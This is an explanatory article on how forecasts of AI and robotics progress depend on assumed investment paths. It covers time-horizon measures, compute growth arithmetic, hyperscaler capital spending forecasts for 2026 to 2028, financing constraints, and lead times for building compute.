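# Conditional forecasts of AI and robotics progress under alternative investment scenarios

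## What it means to forecast AI progress on an assumed level of funding

A forecast of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) or robotics gives a date or a probability for something that machines cannot yet do. Training AI systems and building robots costs a great deal, so any such forecast depends on how much funding is available. Forecasters often leave their assumption about funding unstated. They can state it by making a conditional forecast, which is a prediction of what will happen if a given condition holds, for example that spending stays flat until 2030.

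*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates when AI will succeed half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person a month. If the computing power that OpenAI devotes to research and training keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate, the date is 2029. Under OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028, the date is 2033. The four-year delay is the estimated effect of the slower growth in funding. For success 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Both dates extrapolate a trend in which the length of task that AI could handle doubled about every seven months. Models released in 2026 ran ahead of that trend, so both dates are probably too late.

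Other forecasters find a smaller gap. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At that pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When Lifland and Kokotajlo also allowed for slower growth in training compute and human research staff, the period shifted to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

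In November, the same group moved its February dates much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive during 2027. In February, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation, a less demanding step, was 2029, and Lifland's was the early 2030s. New evidence about the technology thus moved these forecasts more than the adjustment for slower growth had.

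### Forecasts, scenarios and projections

An unconditional forecast predicts what will happen, averaging over every possible course of funding. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reviews one such forecast, made on January 14, 2026, of the longest software tasks that AI would complete half the time by the end of the year. Cotra's median was 24 hours of human work, with 15 hours at the 20th percentile and 40 at the 80th. By early March, a new model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was estimated at about 12 hours on this measure, and Cotra already thought the forecast much too conservative. An error like this teaches little about funding, because it could come from a wrong guess about spending or a wrong guess about research.

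A conditional forecast applies only if its condition holds, so the wording of the condition matters. Lifland and colleagues give their 2027 date "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If investors lost interest and a lack of money delayed research past that date, the slowdown would not be deliberate, so the forecast would still count as wrong.

A scenario is an account of one way events could go, with or without a probability. An investment scenario is an assumed path of spending over time. Planners can use a scenario without agreeing on how likely it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US policy research organization RAND, compares this with defense planning, where officials prepare for a grave contingency even if they think it is improbable.

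A projection extends a trend or a model from chosen inputs, and its arithmetic can be right even if those inputs never come true. Whitfill and colleagues call their OpenAI scenario "primarily illustrative", so the 2033 date is a projection. It becomes a conditional forecast when someone also claims that the model would hold if OpenAI did spend along that path.

Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers underuse forecasts partly because they can learn little from a probability alone about whether their actions would change it, and recommend asking how expected dates would shift under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios.

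### From a decision to invest to the next one

When a company decides to spend more on AI, much of the money becomes capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as chips, data centers and factories. Researchers gain resources after a lead time, the delay between the decision and the first use of what the money buys. In AI, the main resource is compute, the computing power that developers use to train, test and run their systems, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). In robotics, the money must also pay for robots and for data from robots at work. Researchers use these inputs to develop new capabilities, customers pay for some of them, and the revenue helps attract more investment.

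Only the part of a developer's compute used for experiments and training, called R&D compute, contributes to progress. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an illustrative split in which research to make AI more capable takes 64% of the total, other research 4% and serving customers 19%, while 7% stands idle. In its alternative split, serving customers takes 51% and capabilities research about 20%. A developer could have the same chips and spend the same amount under either split, so a forecast conditional on total spending still leaves room for a large change in research. The paper roughly estimates that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development.

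Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that achieve the same capability with less compute, can also substitute for hardware. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from these methods. If a developer has four times as much compute as last year and its methods need a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has grown twelvefold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, but the estimate is rough. Its 95% interval runs from roughly twofold to 37-fold, and one of its inputs comes from just two families of models.

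Forecasts also need a unit for capability, and many in this field use the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, devised the measure and explains it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

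A two-hour horizon means that an AI has, on average, an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, and its success rate varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to each project. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the horizon does not measure physical skills such as a robot's ability to fold laundry or wire a cabinet.

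The measure is also less reliable at the task lengths that matter most for long-range forecasts. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It still warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and a month of work is about 160 hours. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

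Increasing the length of tasks that AI can complete by a given multiple is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who fits a trend partly to the easier range and extends it to month-long tasks assumes that this difference does not matter.

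The last link, from revenue back to investment, was visible in November 2026, when the research firm SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower growth in new recurring revenue at leading AI developers, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of US data centers. The spending level that an AI forecaster might take as given was itself a forecast, and it changed partly in response to AI sales.

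Expectations of AI progress also influence investment. Sarma and colleagues point out that the firms investing the most are often the ones predicting the fastest progress, so their spending is weak independent evidence that the predictions are right. These firms may also be spending because they fear a rival will achieve that progress first.

AI that helps with research can also speed up progress before it has earned any revenue. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that is roughly right, a given cut in funding could have a different effect in 2027 than it would have had in 2023. Whitfill and colleagues state that their forecast holds only if there is no "software-only singularity", a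 runaway process in which AI keeps improving AI software without needing more hardware.

### The level of spending and its growth rate

"Less funding" can mean a lower amount or a slower increase, and over several years the two have very different consequences. Sarma and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models has grown fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. At fourfold growth, a developer would have 4^t times today's compute after t years.

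If the level is permanently halved but the growth rate stays the same, compute after t years is ½ × 4^t, which equals 4^(t − 0.5), so the developer stays half a year behind the old path. If growth instead drops from fourfold to twofold a year, compute after t years is 2^t. This halves the growth rate on a logarithmic scale, from two doublings a year to one, so an amount of compute due in two years takes four, and an amount due in four years takes eight.

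| Years from now | Fourfold growth | Level halved, fourfold growth | Twofold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 256 | 128 | 16 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 2,048 | 64 |

After one year, the two reduced paths reach the same amount, so that figure alone is not enough to tell whether the developer has lost six months or is falling further behind every year. By the fourth year, the paths differ eightfold. The SemiAnalysis revision has the same ambiguity, because a lower total for 2030 fits both a path that dips and then resumes its old growth and one that has slowed permanently.

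When chips improve, the same budget buys more operations each year, so compute can grow even if spending stays flat. Whitfill and colleagues assume that operations per dollar keep improving as they did from 2018 to 2025.

How much slower compute growth reduces capability depends on algorithmic progress. If algorithmic progress continues at 3.5-fold a year whatever the hardware budget, effective compute grows 14-fold a year on the old path and sevenfold on the slower one, so its growth rate on a log scale falls by about a quarter. But researchers need compute to test new methods. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as it does in Whitfill and colleagues' model of time horizons, the rate falls by half.

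### Combining several funding scenarios

A forecaster who does not know which path spending will take can still reach a single number, by weighting the forecast for each path by the chance of that path. The figures here are invented. Suppose that until 2030 spending continues to grow with probability 0.50, flattens with probability 0.35 and falls with probability 0.15. Suppose also that the chance of some milestone by 2030 is 0.6 if spending continues to grow, 0.4 if it flattens and 0.2 if it falls. Then the overall chance is

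0.50 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.30 + 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.47.

The sum works only if the cases do not overlap and together cover every possibility, so "flattens" needs a definition, such as growth between minus 10% and plus 10% a year.

A second forecaster could assign the same probabilities to the three spending levels but put the milestone's probability at 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 under them. The total is again 0.47. Anyone who saw only the two totals would think the forecasters agreed, though the second thinks funding matters much more. A third forecaster could keep the first one's probabilities for the milestone but assign 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40 to the spending levels. The total would then be 0.36, and the first and third forecasters would disagree only about spending.

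Keeping the parts separate also makes the forecast easier to revise. If news ruled out continued growth and gave the first forecaster no other information, the probabilities of the other two cases would keep the same ratio and rise to 0.70 and 0.30. The overall chance would fall from 0.47 to 0.34. The drop from 0.6 to 0.2 across the cases doesn't measure the harm a funding cut would do, because whatever made spending fall might have slowed research anyway.

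## Why companies, investors and governments fund AI

The probability a forecaster gives each spending path should depend on why people pay for AI and how quickly those reasons could change. Most of the money comes from hyperscalers, the companies that own the largest cloud data centers. On October 14, 2026, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that nine cloud companies' capital expenditure would reach $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) lists the nine as Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

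The five American companies in this group spent about $150 billion in each of 2022 and 2023. Their spending rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is $755 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) takes these figures mainly from company filings. The 2026 total would be about 2.4% of US GDP, compared with roughly 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because the companies also spend abroad and some of the money goes to things like Amazon's warehouses.

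Some of the increase in spending goes to higher prices rather than more computing. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by more than 90% in 2027, to nearly $920 billion, while shipments rise by almost 36%, so revenue per server would rise by about 40%. Some of that pays for more powerful machines, and some pays for memory and other components that are in short supply. TrendForce cited these costs, along with the advance payments that some suppliers now ask for, as reasons for raising its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60%. Converting the extra spending into compute at last year's prices would therefore overestimate how much compute it buys.

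### Expected revenue

Companies build data centers because they expect to sell what the data centers produce. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published detailed accounts in November 2026 as it prepared to sell shares to the public. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.95 billion, 1,127% more than a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). But Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that quarterly revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, and that the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million.

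The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but Sacra, a research firm, attributes $21.9 billion of it to changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and other financing instruments, which cost Anthropic no cash. The operating loss is a better guide to the business. Revenue was 1.72 times spending on compute and infrastructure, down from 2.08 times in the second quarter, and Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. A company that pays extra for compute at short notice probably has more demand than capacity, so the operating loss isn't in itself a sign of weak sales.

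Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic's future spending commitments total $895 billion. At its third-quarter revenue rate, the company would need about 13 years to take in that much, so it is counting on growth, new investors or both. Investors' valuation of the company also assumes growth. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that a valuation of $965 billion requires gross margins of 40–50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times the current annual rate.

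Expectations like these could fall within months. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges for tokens, the units of data that its models process, so customers can cut their bills by using the models less. Blodget (2026), in *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, estimated that sales barely grew between July and September, though Blodget reconstructed the monthly figures from news reports.

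Costs usually take longer to fall, but companies can end some commitments early. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total. According to the investment blog inter.capital, either side can leave on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is locked into only about $4 billion.

### Rivalry and beliefs about future AI

A company may invest even when its own returns look poor, if it expects that a rival would otherwise take the market. Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics, a research firm, thinks hyperscalers will keep spending heavily after the boom fades, partly to stay ahead in a "winner-takes-most" race. Redwood's other reasons are that equipment wears out and that large operators have lower unit costs (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*).

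*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found no clear relationship between how much a company uses AI and the share of its revenue that goes to capital expenditure. The surge in capital expenditure came from a few technology companies, including Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The paper interprets their jump in spending from 2023 as the start of an infrastructure race, but the same pattern would appear without a race if these companies were building capacity to rent to everyone else.

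The pressure to keep up with rivals fades slowly while they all keep spending, because a company that stops alone risks losing its position. It could fade quickly if a leading company cut back and kept its customers. There are small signs of restraint in China. Alibaba has said it may lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers worldwide, and Tencent is considering how to get more from its AI spending in 2028, according to a Chinese news report, 环球网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”，投行测算AI资本开支拐点渐近* (2026).

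Some investors are also paying for AI that does not exist yet. Wachter and Wachter quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who envisions industry-wide infrastructure spending of "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". An investor who expects this will not stop investing because of one weak quarter. Beliefs about future AI can still change quickly when new models appear, as they did when the AI Futures Project changed its forecast dates during 2026, and disappointing models could presumably shift them in the opposite direction.

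### The cost and supply of finance

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centers mostly out of profits, but they now borrow a growing share of the cost. In August 2026, J.P. Morgan estimated that they could issue about $1.7 trillion more in high-grade bonds. Prices of AI-related bonds had recently weakened, which the bank attributed to buyers wanting better terms on new bonds. It said the market still had room for more (*Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI*, 2026).

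By November the bank was more cautious. It expected companies to raise $450 billion for AI in the public investment-grade bond market in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, but warned that debt markets were close to their limit. According to 环球网, it estimated that new data centers would cost $7 trillion from 2027 to 2031, and that $2.9 trillion of this would have to be equity, mostly from the companies' own cash flow. If that is right, hyperscalers' ability to keep building depends increasingly on their ordinary businesses, such as advertising and retail.

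Smaller cloud companies have fewer other resources to draw on. CoreWeave and similar firms have borrowed tens of billions of dollars, which they can repay only if customers keep buying much more AI compute each year. Blodget argues that rising interest rates and slower revenue growth now both threaten these firms. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Is AI crowding out other investment?* points out that AI companies in general need large amounts of capital while savings are falling and interest rates are already high.

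Some of the finance comes from suppliers through "circular financing", in which a company such as the chipmaker Nvidia invests in its customers or guarantees their debts, and they buy its products. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) cites an estimate by Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, that Nvidia's share of such corporate commitments is about $700 billion. A fall in chip sales would weaken Nvidia's ability to support its customers just when they needed it.

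Outside finance can reverse faster than any other driver of AI investment, since bond buyers can change their terms in a day. The effect on construction would take longer to appear, because data centers take years to build and developers raise the money in advance, so much of what they borrow in 2027 will pay for projects in 2028.

### State policy

Public money is still a small part of the total. On July 30, 2026, the European Commission opened a €30 billion tender for up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centers with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each. About €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states, and €20 billion from private investors. The Commission had already received 77 informal proposals covering 60 sites, and it plans to choose the winners in early 2027, according to *AI拉升全球经济，脆弱临界点又在哪？* (高, 2026). The whole program, spread over several years, amounts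 to less than 5% of the nine cloud companies' 2026 spending.

Governments cannot easily withdraw from signed contracts, so public spending reverses slowly once it begins. But this program depends on private investors for two-thirds of its money, and a fall in the markets could stop it before construction starts.

Governments can also discourage investment. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us* names political opposition and higher financing costs as factors that could cut spending. A reader replying to the online essay *Finance and AI Timelines* suggested that if private money ran out, the United States and China might provide public funds to avoid losing an AI race to each other. This is a guess about a situation that has not arisen.

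### Staged investment

Investors often commit money in stages. They pay for a first step, look at the result, and then decide whether to pay for the next. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and has a 30% chance of returning $250 billion, with nothing back if it fails. Paying for all of it at once gives an average result, in billions of dollars, of

0.30 × 250 − 100 = −25.

Now suppose a $10 billion trial would reveal whether the project will succeed, and the investor spends the remaining $90 billion only if it will. The average result is

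−10 + 0.30 × (250 − 90) = 38.

A successful project costs $100 billion either way. The $63 billion improvement comes entirely from the 70% of cases in which the project fails and the investor keeps the $90 billion.

A real trial would be less informative. If it approves every good project and a fraction f of the bad ones, the average result is 38 − 63f. The investor breaks even when f is about 0.6, so a trial can miss more than half of the bad projects and still be worth paying for.

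Competition can make it better to skip the trial. If the chance of success is 60%, an investor gains $50 billion on average by spending everything at once and $86 billion by starting with a trial. But if rivals use the delay to take part of the market, so that success returns only $180 billion, the average gain from starting with a trial falls to $44 billion, less than the gain from spending everything at once.

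Investing in stages makes spending jump, which matters for forecasts. In the original example, the investor spends a total of $10 billion if the trial fails and $100 billion if it succeeds. The average is $37 billion, but the investor never spends that amount, so a forecaster who fed it into a model of AI progress would be using a spending path that can't happen.

The contracts of AI companies fall between these two extremes. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is close to a staged investment, because it can end on short notice. Microsoft, by contrast, had signed $196.6 billion of leases by March 2026 that were due to start at various times between then and its 2031 fiscal year. Andrew Caplin, an economist at New York University, argues that AI spending is valuable partly because companies learn from doing it, according to *Brief #13* of Windfall Trust's newsletter on the economics of AI.

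### What spending reveals about investors' beliefs

Wachter and Wachter tried to work backward from capital spending to what companies must expect from AI. In their model, a company with productivity z and capital K produces

Y = z^(1−α) K^α,

where α is capital's share of output. The company adds capital until one more dollar of it would earn just enough to cover depreciation, δ, and the return that investors require, r. If no further jump in productivity is expected, the best amount of capital is

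K = z × [α / (r + δ)]^(1/(1−α)).

Capital should therefore rise in the same proportion as productivity. If r and δ stay the same, they cancel out in the comparison of capital before and after the boom, so estimating the change in z doesn't require their values.

Investment has to rise proportionally more than the stock of capital, because it must replace old equipment as well as add new. For example, a hypothetical company with equipment worth $100 billion that loses 30% of its value each year must invest $30 billion a year to keep the total constant. To reach $270 billion in one year, it must invest $200 billion, almost seven times as much. The five American companies' spending is on course to rise about sevenfold between 2022 and 2027. Wachter and Wachter's full calculation implies that the companies expect productivity in the AI sector to reach about 2.7 times its earlier level.

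They then allowed for two more jumps of the same size before the end of 2030, each with a 50% chance. AI adds about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030 and makes up 8% of the economy if neither jump happens, compared with 58 points and 39% if both do. If the jumps are independent, each of these outcomes has a 25% chance. Even the lower GDP figure is well above the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate, based on the tasks AI could do, that AI would raise overall productivity by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

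The calculation gives what companies would have to believe for their spending to be rational, and those beliefs may be wrong. Windfall Trust points out that the figure of 2.7 is too high if companies are overbuilding or spending to keep rivals out. It may be too low if they would like to spend more but can't get the chips. Higher component prices also push the figure up, because Wachter and Wachter treat all spending growth as real, and cheaper finance would show up in the model as faster expected progress.

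Spending is even weaker evidence of a company's confidence when the company can pay in stages, because a company that can stop next year may think success is much less likely than its spending suggests. In the $100 billion example, paying for everything at once makes sense only if the chance of success is above 40%, but paying for the trial makes sense at anything above 6.25%.

Company valuations offer another way to infer investors' beliefs. When *Finance and AI Timelines* was written, investors valued OpenAI at $260 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion and Safe Superintelligence, a startup without a product, at $32 billion. It argues that the three had similar chances of building transformative AI, so the differences in valuation must reflect their chances of becoming ordinary technology giants. It predicts that if the market fell, investors would demand profits and companies would move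 people and compute from frontier research to products.

Anthropic's valuation has since risen almost sixteenfold, so the ranking in that argument is out of date. The conclusion holds up better, because Anthropic could earn the revenue that PitchBook says a $965 billion valuation requires without AI transforming the economy, although that revenue would make it one of the world's largest companies. The conflict between research and profit has also been milder than predicted in the essay, since Anthropic increased its revenue twelvefold in a year while continuing to develop frontier models.

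### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Published forecasts of AI spending cover different groups of companies, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their totals. The UBS figures come from *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, a Reuters article reposted by Read, and the Goldman Sachs figures come from 东方财富网's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026).

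| Forecaster and date (2026) | Coverage | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, reported July 17 | Hyperscalers | $673 billion | Up 25%, to about $840 billion | Up 6%, to about $890 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, September 25 | Five largest US hyperscalers | Just under $800 billion (implied) | $1.2 trillion, up over 50% | No figure |
| TrendForce, October 14 | Nine US and Chinese cloud companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion, up 60% | No figure |
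| Capital Economics, November 6 | AI investment, mainly by hyperscalers | No figure | Slower growth than in 2026 | Down about 10% |
| JPMorgan, reported November 26–27 | All AI-related capital spending | Just over $700 billion (implied) | $1.4 trillion, almost double | Little or no quarterly growth from early in the year |

Forecasters make different assumptions about what limits spending. In June, Goldman Sachs strategist Ryan Hammond estimated that hyperscalers would spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027 if additional AI investment reached 2–3% of GDP, as investment in railways and cars once did. A higher case of $1.4 trillion combined what they could spend from cash flow with what they could borrow in the investment-grade bond market, according to 龙 in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元*.

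TrendForce starts from orders and equipment costs, so part of the growth it forecasts is inflation. JPMorgan starts from construction plans and how companies will finance them. Capital Economics concludes that customers probably won't pay enough to justify the spending, and it is the only one of the five that expects spending to fall. UBS expects spending to level off. 环球网 adds two forecasts that also point to slower growth. Morgan Stanley expects growth to drop to 12% in 2028, and the research firm Entext expects about 25% in 2027.

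The UBS forecast is the oldest of the five, which probably explains some of the gap. Analysts' average forecast for hyperscaler spending in 2027 rose from $920 billion in June to $1.1 trillion in September. According to Econbrowser, by early December hyperscalers were planning to spend $500 billion more in 2027 than in 2026, which would be an increase of 50% or more. The higher forecasts for 2027 therefore look better supported.

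Forecasts for 2028 rest on much less evidence, but they mostly agree that spending growth will slow sharply. According to Apollo, the consensus is that spending will rise from about $1 trillion in 2026 to about $2 trillion in 2030, an average of 19% a year, after a year in which it roughly doubled. A forecast of AI progress that assumes spending will keep growing at its 2026 rate therefore assumes much faster growth than most financial analysts expect.

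### Whether spending has outrun its likely returns

Redwood estimates that annual AI revenue from outside customers would have to grow tenfold by 2030 to justify planned spending, and thinks this would require AI to displace businesses and workers much faster than it has so far. The estimate counts only revenue from outside customers because adding companies' sales together would count some money twice. For example, when Anthropic pays a hyperscaler for compute, part of a customer's payment appears as revenue at both companies.

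There was little evidence in the first half of 2026 that those customers were benefiting. In earnings calls for the first quarter, 54% of companies discussed AI and productivity, but only 2% quantified AI's effect on profits. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reports that a Federal Reserve measure of US productivity, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder, grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026.

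These figures are a weak test of spending whose returns may come years later. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) points out that factories took a long time to gain from electricity because owners first had to reorganize the work. The figures also predate much of the growth in sales. Anthropic's revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter and three and a half times that in the third.

JPMorgan argued in its midyear outlook in June that the hyperscalers were profitable, that debt markets were holding up and that the boom could continue, according to Estrada (2026), in *What bubble?*. Goldman Sachs went further at the time, calling other analysts' forecasts too low. It estimates that the five largest companies need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year over the next few years to break even, an easier target than Redwood's. Shortages also support the case for spending. Suppliers can't make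 enough memory, Anthropic is paying extra for compute, and the server maker Dell had a $95 billion backlog of AI orders at the end of July.

The main dispute is over how long revenue can keep multiplying. Tenfold growth between 2026 and 2030 would require an average increase of 78% a year. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in a single quarter even after slowing down, so the target is not absurd. But one company can grow by taking customers from others, and if Blodget is right about the summer months, even Anthropic's growth has already fallen below the required pace. Falling prices make tenfold growth harder, because customers have to use much more AI before they spend more on it.

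Investors can lose money on a technology that works. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* gives the examples of internet companies, whose shares became overpriced even though the internet worked, and telecommunications firms, which borrowed money to build far more fiber-optic capacity than there was demand for. A forecast of AI progress needs to distinguish a fall in share prices from a fall in construction. After a crash, existing data centers would keep running, perhaps under new owners, but new ones would be harder to finance.

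Redwood expects a mild adjustment, with a 10% fall in AI investment reducing US GDP by about 0.1%. This is partly because the United States imports much of the equipment, so suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea would bear more of the loss. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) questions whether the adjustment would be mild, because falling share prices would also reduce consumer spending, and a disorderly fall would add uncertainty that depresses demand further. In a survey with results dated November 30, macroeconomists most often expected the next US recession to begin in 2029 or later and considered a collapse in AI spending its most likely cause.

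## From spending to computing power

To convert spending into research compute, a forecaster needs to know the price of capacity, the lead time, and how the developer divides its working capacity among serving customers, running experiments and final training (the long computations that produce the models it releases).

### The conversion step by step

The capacity that arrives in year t is

N(t) = I(t − L) / p,

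where I is the money committed, L is the lead time in years and p is the price that the buyer pays for one unit of capacity. Chips last for several years, so total capacity K(t) is the sum of N over every year whose equipment still runs. The amount available for one use, such as experiments, is s × K(t), where s is the share that the developer gives to it.

The financing of Anthropic's expansion indicates what computing power currently costs. The research group Epoch AI reports in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of systems that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Lenders also provided about $15.2 billion for data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Together, these come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, but the data center figure covers only debt, so it understates the cost of the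 buildings.

The next step is to convert gigawatts into chips, which analysts usually count as equivalents of Nvidia's H100. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, equal to about 1.7 million H100s, or 0.9 million per gigawatt. That fleet included older chips, so new systems should provide more computing power per gigawatt. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) puts the full cost of a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips at about $4 million, with each chip worth 2.5 H100s. At that price, $45 billion buys the equivalent of two million H100s, but components have become more expensive since. A middle figure between the two estimates is 1.3 million.

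An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and Nesov assumes that training runs achieve 40% of the maximum. Over a year of 31.5 million seconds, $45 billion of equipment therefore supplies

1.3 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP.

Suppose, using invented shares, that the developer gives 50% of this to customers, 40% to experiments and 10% to final training. Final training then gets 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP a year, about 80 times Nesov's estimate for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. The shares matter a great deal, since Larsen and Dean's two illustrative splits differ about threefold in how much goes to capabilities research. The number of chips is uncertain by about a factor of two.

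Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so rents matter to them as much as chip prices. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. If its fleet averaged 0.9 million H100-equivalents over the year, it paid about $2 per chip per hour. By May 2026, rents across the industry had risen by about 30%, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were competing for scarce capacity. A fixed budget therefore bought 23% fewer chip-hours, even though chip performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. In a slump, rents would probably fall, and a developer whose budget halved could still rent more than half as much compute as before.

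Over longer periods, better hardware and higher spending both increase computing power. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that over the last decade compute per dollar has improved about 1.5-fold a year and investment has grown about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that compute has grown about 3.75-fold a year. Investment accounts for about 70% of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

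### Why lead times grow with scale

In 2025, Epoch AI argued that developers wait longer for compute when they build at a larger scale, because each increase in scale brings a new constraint.

| Main constraint | Developer's compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
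| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A customer can reserve cloud chips within days, but Meta waited six months for 10,000 chips to expand a cluster. Upgrading a factory takes about two years because manufacturing equipment, largely from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12–18 months to arrive, and engineers then need time to install it and reduce defects. A new factory also requires permits and construction. The lead time rises from about zero for spending of $30 million to between four and five years for $300 billion. That range spans four tenfold increases, so Epoch AI estimated that each one adds roughly a year.

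OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, which Epoch AI estimated was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI moved the date to around 2035 after allowing for longer lead times.

The delay reaches five years because Epoch AI assumes staged investment, in which each round of spending starts only after the previous one has brought returns, so the delays add up. Based on size alone, the last cluster should take only about 1.8 years longer to build than the first, since a trillion dollars is 67 times $15 billion, or 1.8 tenfold steps.

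A simplified calculation gives nearly the same result. Suppose each round multiplies compute by 2.2 and would take one year without extra delays. Each round then adds log₁₀(2.2), or about 0.34 years, to the lead time. Five rounds take 1.34, 1.68, 2.03, 2.37 and 2.71 years, for a total of about ten years instead of five. Together they raise $15 billion to about $770 billion. If investors ordered each expansion before seeing returns on the last one, the rounds would overlap and the total delay would be closer to two years.

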